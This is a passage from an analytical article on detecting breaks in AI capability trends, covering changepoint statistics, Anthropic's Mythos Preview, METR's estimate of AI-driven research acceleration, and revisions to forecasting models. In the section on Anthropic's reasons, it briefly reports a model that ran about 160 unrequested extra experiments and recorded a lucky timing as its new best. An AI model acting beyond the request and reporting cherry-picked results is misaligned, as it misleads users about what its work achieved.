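The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is another way to penalise the more complicated fit. For a curve with p parameters, it is

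BIC = n × ln(S / n) + p × ln(n)

where S is the curve's sum of squared residuals and a lower value is better. In the example, the second line reduces the first term by 20 × ln(1.6) = 9.4. It needs three extra parameters, counting the break date, and they add 3 × ln(20) = 9.0. The two-line fit wins by 0.4, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. So the same data look fairly convincing in a naive Chow test and almost neutral under BIC.

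Expanding-window cross-validation instead tests how well the curves forecast. The analyst fits each curve to the earliest data, measures its error over the following months, adds one more observation, and repeats. A curve that fits noise will usually forecast badly. A six-month forecast takes six months to check, so this method is slow to confirm a recent change of trend.

### A running probability of change

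A forecaster who has to decide something after every release would rather have a probability that keeps up with the data. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, provide one. Their method tracks the run length, which is the number of observations since the last change. It keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates all of them when a new observation arrives:

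1. Predict the new observation separately for each run length, using only the data from that run.
2. Multiply the probability of each run length by the probability density it gave to the observation.
3. Move a fraction of each result, called the hazard, to a run length of zero, and add one to the other run lengths.
4. Rescale the results so that they add up to one.

The hazard is the assumed chance of a change at each step. If changes come once every 20 models on average, it is 1/20.

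Suppose a change is a jump to a new level, and new levels have a spread of three standard deviations around the old trend. After a long quiet period, one model lands two standard deviations above trend and the next lands three above. With a hazard of 1/20, the probability of a recent change is 9% after the first of these models and 85% after the second. With a hazard of 1/100, it is 2% and then 51%. *Bayesian Online Change Point Detection for Baseline Shifts* (2022) describes the same effect, that assuming more frequent changes makes the detector more sensitive. Choosing the hazard is therefore another way to trade false alarms against delay.

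This basic version allows for only ordinary noise and lasting change. With a hazard of 1/20, a single model four standard deviations above trend gives a 96% probability of lasting change. The earlier calculation, which also allowed for artefacts and one-offs, gave only 19% after the same reading, so anyone who uses a changepoint detector on benchmark scores should add those two explanations.

Adams and MacKay also had far more data than AI forecasters do. They demonstrated the method on 4,050 oil-industry measurements of the rock in a well, three years of daily stock returns, and 111 years of coal-mining disasters.

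### One large error, then another

Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, look at the errors that follow a large forecast error to judge whether it was an outlier or the start of something lasting. If it was an outlier, the next error should be close to zero. If it came from a location shift (economists' term for a jump to a new level), the next error should be about as large as the first, and if it came from a change of slope, the next error should be larger.

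This works only if the forecaster doesn't refit the old trend to the surprising observation, since refitting would bend the trend line towards that observation and shrink the next error. Castle and colleagues therefore add a term to the model that absorbs the first error completely and leaves the old trend unchanged. If the next forecast misses in the same direction, they test whether a new level or a new slope can explain both errors.

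They tried this on UK consumer prices, which rose so fast after mid-2021 that annual inflation passed 9% in 2022. Their method found four changes of trend between 2021 and 2023, three of them after two large monthly errors in a row. After the errors of April and May 2022, it forecast prices 16 months ahead with a typical error of about 0.5%. They did this afterwards, knowing inflation had surged, and they looked at a graph to date one break to two months before the first large error. But each forecast used only data from before the period it covered.

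Two errors in a row are strong evidence when each is large compared with the noise. In simulations, Castle and colleagues detected more than 90% of slope changes at the first new observation if the change moved the series by at least four standard deviations per period, and at the second if it moved the series by at least two. In the worked example, doubling the rate of progress moves the index by only 1.1 standard deviations per release. AI forecasters should therefore expect to need three or four releases, which arrive every two months, where the economists needed two monthly observations.

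### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how well their capability index, the basis of the ECI, would reveal a sudden acceleration. They simulated a world in which the capabilities of new models began to improve twice as fast in 2027. A typical simulation had 60 models a year and 30 benchmarks, with each model tested on a random quarter of the benchmarks. The detection method estimated every model's capability from the benchmark scores alone, fitted a two-piece line to the leading models, and reported an acceleration if the ratio of the two slopes passed a threshold.

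When noise was moderate and every model accelerated, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Noise mattered most. Raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Fourfold and eightfold accelerations were not much easier to detect than a doubling.

When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, the method also raised false alarms, reporting an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, and in 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. A forecaster who gave a recent doubling a 10% chance would raise that to 23% after an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, and suggest that better statistical methods could reduce the error rate.

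Two to three months is probably optimistic for real data too. The simulated models all fell around one trend, whereas many real releases are small or cheap models far below the frontier, so leading models appear less often than in the simulation.

On the historical data, the method placed a break in April 2024 with a slope ratio of 1.95, which did not count as a detection because Ho and colleagues had set the threshold at 2. A threshold of 2 will miss a true doubling about half the time, because an unbiased estimate of the ratio will fall below 2 that often. Their paper appeared in December 2025, 20 months after the estimated break.

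### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI analyzed the same period more thoroughly in April 2026, using four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and two indexes, one built from several mathematics benchmarks and the other from WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. It fitted eight curves to each measure. These included a straight line, a two-piece line that was reduced to a single line if BIC didn't favor the break, and a hyperbola, the fastest-growing of the eight, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI also tried separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

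It evaluated the curves by expanding-window cross-validation, with six months set in advance as the main forecast period. It then checked whether dropping any single observation would change which curve ranked first.

On three of the four measures, progress had clearly accelerated compared with a single line fitted from 2023 onwards. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts, and this fit produced the jump and the two to three times steeper trend for reasoning models. Several other curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not say whether progress had settled at a new steady rate or was still speeding up. The two possibilities lead to similar forecasts over six months but vastly different ones over five years.

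WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a real change in trend. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning works well. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

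Cross-validation protects against curves that fit noise, but not against hindsight in choosing which curves to test. Epoch AI wrote its list of curves in 2026, when it was already clear that reasoning models had mattered. A forecaster in mid-2024 would have had no reason to draw a separate line for them.

The dates don't neatly fit the explanation either. In a simpler analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* put the break in the ECI trend in April 2024 (a 90% acceleration) and the break in the time horizon trend in October 2024 (a 40% acceleration). Reasoning models arrived between those dates, in September 2024. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises this problem and adds that several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend.

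Part of the mismatch could come from the fitting method. If scores really jumped in September 2024, a two-piece line that doesn't allow jumps has to steepen earlier to reach the higher scores, which shifts the estimated break back to the spring. But Epoch AI's table of ECI scores partly supports the post. The best non-reasoning score barely moved between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, from 126.2 to 126.5. It then rose by 11 points in the year to GPT-4.5. The average of 6 points a year for non-reasoning models therefore combines a flat year and a fast one. These early scores are imprecise, and GPT-4's 90% interval is nine points wide, but something besides reasoning may have sped up progress in 2024. The evidence that progress accelerated is much stronger than the evidence about when the acceleration began or what caused it.

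### A break in research skill

The most recent possible regime change is in how well models do AI research. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured "experimental research taste", the ability to design good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It gave 20 models eight open-ended research tasks, each with 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an Nvidia AI chip. Each model only proposed and interpreted experiments, while the same AI agent wrote and ran the code for all of them, so programming skill had little effect on the result. At least two human experts did each task under the same conditions, and the best human attempt set the standard.

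Jaffe and Sherburn's main measure is the compute multiplier. If the expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They compare each pair of runs at the weaker run's final score, then average over runs and tasks. A multiplier of 2 is equivalent to giving the researcher a chip that runs experiments twice as fast, so forecasters can use it directly in models of how AI might speed up its own development. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37.

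Chow tests for a change of trend, run at every release date with at least three models on either side, gave the largest F, 26.5, at the release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. To allow for the date having been chosen by searching, the same search was run on 3,000 simulated series without a break, and fewer than one in a thousand of them produced an F as large. The multiplier had doubled every 14 months before that date and doubled every 3.0 months (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0) after it.

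The evidence that the slope changed is strong, but the date and size of the change are less certain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the break fell on GPT-5.2 in 48% of cases and mostly on nearby releases in the rest. Only six of the 17 models in the fit came out before the break, so the old doubling time could be anywhere from 6.6 to 54 months. When they left out the two newest models, 82% of resamples still showed a break.

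The same runs show no significant break in the performance multiplier, which compares the quality of the final results and ignores how long they took. It doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, and a break as large as the one in the data would appear by chance 12% of the time. The performance multiplier can diverge from the compute multiplier because scores often improve slowly late in a run, so a slightly better researcher can match the expert's final score much sooner. Claude Opus 5.5's final results were only 3% better than those of Opus 5.0, but its compute multiplier was 78% higher. A forecaster who cares about the speed of AI research has good reason to use the compute multiplier, but should not describe its break as a general leap in the quality of models' research.

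The tasks also favour models in the way Epoch AI warned about, because each has a clear score that a computer can calculate quickly. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested roughly halved. Because both fell by similar proportions, the result doesn't suggest that the trend would be slower on less tidy problems, but two models are too few to be sure.

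The change hardly showed in the ECI, whose record rose at about 15 points a year between GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 and Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, close to the rate since 2024. But each ECI point now came with a much larger gain in research skill. The compute multiplier had doubled every 15.7 points before GPT-5.2 and doubled every 4.6 points afterwards. A forecaster who used the ECI to predict research automation would have seen small residuals from the ECI trend all year while the link between the two was changing. Jaffe and Sherburn published the evidence in October 2026, ten months after the estimated break.

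## What happened when Anthropic's models rose above their trend in 2026?

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that scored well above the company's own capability trend. Nobody could know then whether later models would do the same. The evidence arrived over the next seven months, and the conclusion it supported changed several times.

### April: a bend in the AECI

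Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks released with the announcement, introduced the AECI. The AECI uses Epoch AI's method for the ECI, with Anthropic's own data added. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public records, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models have taken both the public and the internal tests, so the link between the two sets of results is weak, and AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores.

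Anthropic then plotted its own models' scores over time, using each model's best score across settings. It left out any model that did not beat all its predecessors, so only a few data points remained. It fitted a two-piece line three times, placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the break was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. Growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6.

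The higher ratio is much less reliable. Opus 4.6 came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, so the later slope depends almost entirely on two scores. If each had an independent error of 2 points, the slope between them would have a standard error of about 17 points a year, which is more than the old rate itself. The slope also depends on which date is used for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before its release. At the old rate, scores would rise about 1.8 points in that time.

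To estimate the uncertainty in each model's estimated capability, Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time using a random 80% of the benchmarks. The error bars for Mythos Preview were large because most benchmarks were too easy for it. The curve that links capability to benchmark scores is about five times flatter at a score of 95% than at 50%, so a one-point error in the score shifts the estimated capability about five times as far. Refitting shows how much the existing benchmarks disagree, but not how the model would have scored on harder ones. Anthropic named the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

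The bend also remained when Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, although its size varied a lot. Anthropic then refitted the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. Figures from this check would have shown how often the method raises false alarms, but Anthropic gave none. A similar method from Ho and colleagues raised false alarms in 38% of simulations with steady progress.

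### Four reasons to doubt an AI-driven doubling

Anthropic's safety policy has a capability threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research, for example by doubling the pace of progress. The company worries about a feedback loop in which each model speeds up work on the next, so an acceleration counts towards the threshold only if AI caused it. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that the 2026 rise above trend was not an AI-driven doubling of the pace of progress.

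Anthropic's most direct evidence was that human researchers had made the gains. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that they had not had significant help from the weaker models available at the time. Anthropic admitted that this was also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details would reveal its research. Some outside reviewers received more information, but everyone else had to take the company's word. Even if the claim was entirely right, it explained why progress had sped up but not whether the faster pace would last. Human researchers also developed the first reasoning models, and the acceleration linked to those has lasted since 2024.

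Anthropic next argued that Mythos Preview's score reflects the work that went into building it, so any help from AI must have come from earlier models. Anyone can check that logic, but it shows only that Mythos Preview didn't cause its own rise above the trend. If earlier models had already doubled the pace of progress, a stronger one would presumably raise it further. The AECI is also a poor early warning, because a model's effect on research appears only in its successors' scores.

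The third argument was about productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic calculated that this made overall progress less than twice as fast, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. It estimated that doubling the speed of progress would require a productivity gain of about fortyfold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

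Anthropic did not publish the calculation, but we can roughly reconstruct it. Suppose the pace of progress is proportional to productivity raised to a fixed power. If a fortyfold productivity gain doubles the pace, the power is ln 2 / ln 40, or 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress 4^0.19 = 1.3 times as fast.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) later set out a model in which a much smaller productivity gain would double the pace of AI progress. In this model, capabilities improve through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the overall pace to double. If researchers' labour and experimental compute matter about equally, the pace of algorithmic progress grows with the square root of productivity, so productivity has to rise six to nine times.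 Cotra widens this range to four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

| Productivity gain | Pace of progress implied by Anthropic's estimate | Pace of progress on Cotra's assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.3 times | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| 9 times | 1.5 times | 2.0 to 2.3 times |
| 40 times | 2.0 times | 3.7 to 4.5 times |

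In both columns, a fourfold productivity gain is not enough to double progress, so the argument did support Anthropic's conclusion. Productivity would have to rise another tenfold to double progress on Anthropic's figures, but only about another twofold on Cotra's assumptions.

The fourfold figure was doubtful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if all its technical staff did four hours of work in every hour. The post called this very unlikely. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. But if staff exaggerated their productivity gains, Anthropic's conclusion would be more likely to hold, since a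 smaller gain produces a smaller acceleration.

Finally, Anthropic reported that several people had claimed, in the first weeks of internal use, that Mythos Preview had independently made a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed up, each contribution was real but smaller than it had seemed, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a human had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, because it had looked only at positive claims. People tend to report the cases that look most impressive, so some were likely to look less impressive on inspection whatever the model's true effect, and contributions that nobody noticed were never counted.

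| Anthropic's reason | Which AI models' help it concerns | What outsiders could check in April |
|---|---|---|
| Human researchers made the gains | Earlier models | Nothing, except for selected reviewers |
| The measure looks backward | Earlier models | The logic |
| A fourfold productivity gain doesn't double progress | Mythos Preview | The arithmetic, but not the survey or the assumed effect of productivity |
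| Early claims shrank on inspection | Mythos Preview | Nothing |

Anthropic relied most on a different judgement, that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. This judgement was based on its staff's extensive use of the model and was also hard for outsiders to check. The company published some examples of the model's failures. In one, after finishing a user's request to make a program faster, the model ran about 160 more experiments, many of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky time of 7.473 microseconds as its new best when the typical time was about 7.58. Anthropic's automated research tasks could no longer show whether the model was below the capability threshold, because it exceeded the top human thresholds on all of them. The company concluded that the model had not reached the capability threshold, but held this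 conclusion with "less confidence than for any prior model".

### Opus 4.7 lands near the old line

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and conceded that Opus 4.7 was the weaker model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). In the Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic compared both models with a straight line through eight earlier frontier models. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At that rate, the gaps equal about one month and five months of progress, respectively.

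Mythos Preview now looked like a one-off. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Mowshowitz joked that straight lines on graphs were "somehow still undefeated" and attributed Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size.

If extra size was the cause, Opus 4.7 was a poor test. The old trend line followed Anthropic's best model at each date, and by mid-April that was Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left Opus 4.7 out of the slope ratio. Opus 4.7 was a smaller model, and its position near the line showed only that smaller models were improving at their usual pace. If extra size gave a lasting advantage, later models in the larger class would stay above the line while Opus models stayed close to it. That would count as a regime change, because the frontier would have moved to a new level.

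The timing also weakened the test. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for only seven weeks when Opus 4.7 came out, so any help it gave them would barely have begun to show in other models.

Suppose a forecaster thought that Opus 4.7 had an 80% chance of landing near the trend line if Mythos Preview was a one-off, and a 50% chance if the faster pace was real. A result near the line would then have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, which would raise the probability of a one-off from 50% to 62%. The likelihood ratio for the next model in the four-hypothesis example was 10 because that model was a direct successor to the surprising one.

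Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview either.

### June: a separate measurement in cybersecurity

Mythos Preview's most striking skill was cybersecurity, which was why Anthropic restricted access to the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index, using a modified version of Epoch's ECI method. Most of the benchmarks test how well a model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a known weakness in software.

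On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the linear trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had argued that the two models were equally good. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to the fact that some groups had tested an earlier version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Both models also scored close to the maximum on several of the first benchmarks used to compare them, which made a real gap hard to see.

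Epoch AI's index used different benchmarks from most of those in the AECI, and other organisations had produced many of the scores, so the whole anomaly was unlikely to be an artefact of Anthropic's internal tests. But exploit writing is a narrow skill, and the index could not distinguish a one-off from a lasting change any better than the AECI could. GPT-5.5 was also above the line, so the cybersecurity trend itself may have been getting steeper, and the surprise may not have been specific to Anthropic.

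Evidence about the models' ability to find weaknesses, rather than exploit them, was harder to interpret. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses on public record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models to find weaknesses, so organisations were also searching much harder. In curl, a heavily audited software project, Mythos Preview found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms.

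### August to November: the margin disappears

Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) noted that Anthropic had become less confident in that judgement because its most concrete tests were saturating.

METR also read a private version of the report, whose contents *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 still reported no sustained doubling that the company could attribute to AI.

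On 5 November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the results of an eleven-week investigation inside the company. Its staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

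| METR's estimate | Recent rate compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| AECI, all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 also unsurprising |

The 95% interval accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the wider range comes from changing an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and that METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A reader who saw only the interval would have ruled out an estimate of 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, even though one reasonable version of the same analysis allows it.

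The main estimate depended on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. Several unreleased models scored too high to fit that pattern. METR placed these on the same timeline as public releases by dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could use it.

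A jump could still be part of the explanation. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. METR's recent trend rises by about 29 points a year, so the old rate was about 15. The steeper slope would account for about 25 of last year's 29 points, leaving about 4 for the jump. Two of the unreleased models also share their dates with public ones, and dprkay suspects that each pair is two versions of one underlying model. If so, the graph contains less independent evidence than the number of data points suggests.

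The acceleration was only 1.4 when METR included every developer's models, which raises a further doubt. METR offered two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Anthropic had also made relatively slow progress before late 2025, which inflates the ratio. If its normal rate was 20% higher than METR measured, Anthropic's acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. The record score on the public ECI gives some support for caution, because it rose at nearly the same rate in early 2026 as it had since 2024. However, a single company can speed up without changing that record much, for instance by catching up with its competitors.

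### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI contributed about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without AI would still have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, which fits what Anthropic's researchers had said in April about the gains behind Mythos Preview.

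The 80% figure is a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One said hiring was probably the largest cause. In informal polls, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra noted that this was close to the tenfold gain that might by then be needed to keep progress at twice its old rate, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The match is only weak support, since METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and Cotra's tenfold figure could easily be much too high or too low.

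Readers could not check the attribution to AI because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of training, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing this material could help other developers accelerate. METR reported that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret even the full evidence.

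METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. Its assessment is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone, since outsiders examined the data and drew their own conclusions. But the benchmark scores still came from Anthropic, so METR's work was closer to checking the company's measurements than to making its own. Bot Mutiny also lists METR's reasons its estimate could be wrong. Automation may be closer than it appears, which would make the true figure higher, while causes other than AI could make it lower. The benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and nobody knows how far better scores on well-specified tasks carry over to open-ended work.

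### Google DeepMind's above-trend model

Google DeepMind had a similar surprise when Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. In October, the company credited more compute and more organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). It reported no significant speed-up in its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

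The October account and Kavukcuoglu's remark seem to conflict, but both could be true. If new ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep improving at its old rate. AI could then account for much of the progress while the index kept rising in a straight line.

That possibility also affects how Anthropic uses the AECI. In April, Anthropic argued that if overall progress had not accelerated, it could be reasonably sure that AI had not caused any acceleration. This holds only if people keep contributing at their old pace. If their contribution slowed by a third and AI made up the difference, the AECI's trend would not change, even though AI would be responsible for a third of the progress.

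### What the April reading justified

To judge the April reading fairly, we have to set METR's findings aside. If Anthropic's models normally have a standard deviation of about 2 points around the trend, Mythos Preview's 5.8 points put it roughly three standard deviations above the line. With a reading that high and the invented priors from the earlier four-hypothesis example, the probabilities are 36% each for noise and artefact, and 14% each for a one-off and a regime change.

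The system card also described outside tests. In one, an external group gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The group thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. These tests showed a large improvement on problems outside the AECI, though they did not repeat the AECI measurement. If they count as passing the independent check in the earlier example, the probabilities of a one-off and a regime change rise to about 43% each. With a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for Opus 4.7, the probability of a regime change then falls to about a third.

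The exact figure depends on invented numbers, but any similar calculation would give a substantial chance of a lasting change. A forecaster in April therefore needed to plan for very different possible outcomes in October.

| What Mythos Preview turned out to be | Next frontier model's distance above the old line after six months |
|---|---|
| A one-off | about 0 points |
| A jump to a new level | about 6 points |
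| A jump, then 1.86 times the old slope | about 12 points |
| A jump, then 4.3 times the old slope | about 28 points |

The last row deserved little weight even then, because its slope of 4.3 depended on two scores 61 days apart. The slope of 1.86 used a longer period and was the better estimate of the slope if the acceleration continued. METR's later estimate of 1.9 is close to 1.86, but the agreement is partly luck, because the uncertainty around both figures is much wider than the gap between them.

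Anthropic was justified in April in thinking that AI had probably not doubled the company's pace of research. The models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were weaker, and a fourfold productivity gain would not have been enough to double the pace under either set of assumptions. But neither this conclusion nor Opus 4.7's score was strong evidence that the old trend would resume, though many people took the two together as a reason to expect it. Faster progress can also last when it comes from human research, and Opus 4.7 had never been a test of the frontier.

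## How should forecasters revise a model that has been surprised?

METR's November estimate for Anthropic contradicted several published forecasts. The most explicit came from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose computer model simulates how AI might take over AI research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues inferred from METR's report that AI had raised Anthropic's pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. In the group's most aggressive forecast, published less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was under 4%.

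### A forecast that had already moved

The group had changed its dates in both directions before. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the single most likely year for AI that matches people at most work, although their median dates were later. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of that change came from a new assumption that AI would speed up research less in the stage before it could fully automate coding, which is the stage METR's report covered.

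In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead refitted the model to recent data (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the dates had moved earlier again, but only slightly, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead felt "somewhat more confident" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

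The April refit worked well for the series it used, since METR later reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months. It didn't prevent the surprise in November, because the larger error was in how the model converted capability into faster research.

### Keeping only the futures that match

Each run of the AI Futures Model draws values for the quantities its authors are unsure about, then simulates how AI and AI research speed each other up. The model is run many times, and the probability of reaching a milestone by a given date is the share of runs that do. If half the runs reach it before 2029, the probability is 50%.

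After METR's report, Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its assumptions unchanged, discarded every run that did not match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026, and calculated a new forecast from the rest. This is a simple form of Bayes's rule. All runs start with equal weight, and the observation has a probability of 1 under runs that match it and 0 under the others. Multiplying the weights by these probabilities and rescaling leaves the matching runs equally weighted. If 300 of 10,000 runs match, and 150 of those reach the milestone by a certain date, the revised probability of reaching it by then is 50%.

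The group's most important milestone was the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), roughly the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. The filtered model's median was February 2027.

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
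|---|---|
| Filtered model | February 2027 |
| Straight line through AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Research speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI does | late 2027 |
| Exponential curve through staff's reported productivity | mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives an earlier date than the straight line partly because it lets automation speed up further automation. It also starts from a higher level of research taste. In the median matching run, AI already had the taste of a typical human researcher by September 2026.

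Lifland and colleagues then added the condition that the speed-up had been 1.2 in May, which made the forecast slower. The excess over the historical pace would have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling every 3.3 months. In a run that had reached only 1.1 by May, the excess would have had to double every 2.1 months to reach 1.7 by November, and the speed-up would then keep growing rapidly. Filtering on November alone had kept many such runs, which the May condition removed.

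None of the authors simply adopted the February date. They forecast that an SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, set a target of March 2028 for an automated researcher working under human supervision, which is a less demanding milestone.

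### When the true cause is missing from the model

A filter only reweights the futures a model has simulated, so it can't add one that the model left out. If none of the simulations include the real cause of the surprise, the runs that survive the filter match the observed number through some other cause.

Suppose a model assumes that AI speeds up research only by becoming more skilled, and that the extra speed doubles every four months. If research now runs at 1.7 times its old pace, the extra 0.7 would grow to 5.6 in a year, for a total of 6.6 times the old pace. But perhaps 0.5 of the 0.7 came from a one-time change, such as giving every employee coding agents, and only 0.2 is still growing. Research would then reach only 3.1 times its old pace after a year. Both accounts fit the November observation equally well, and a model that leaves out one-time changes will repeat that mistake in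 every later forecast.

The surprise is itself evidence that the model is missing something. A forecaster might have thought there was a 20% chance that the model lacked an important mechanism, and a 15% chance of a speed-up this large if it did. If the speed-up had a 3.5% chance under the model, the probability that a mechanism is missing rises to 52%. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong, considering both different parameter values and changes to the model's structure, but could not reach strong conclusions. The February date therefore comes from a model that they believe was wrong, though they don't yet know why.

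Filtering on 1.7 also treats an estimate as a measurement. METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration of 1.3 or 3, and its figure for AI's share was a guess. A forecaster can allow for this by weighting each run by how probable METR's estimate would be if that run were true. The next table uses invented shares of runs and a typical error of about 20% in the estimate.

| True speed-up | Share of runs before the report | After filtering for at least 1.7 | After weighting for error |
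|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| 1.3 | 26% | 0% | 38% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 0% | 32% |
| 1.8 | 3% | 100% | 10% |

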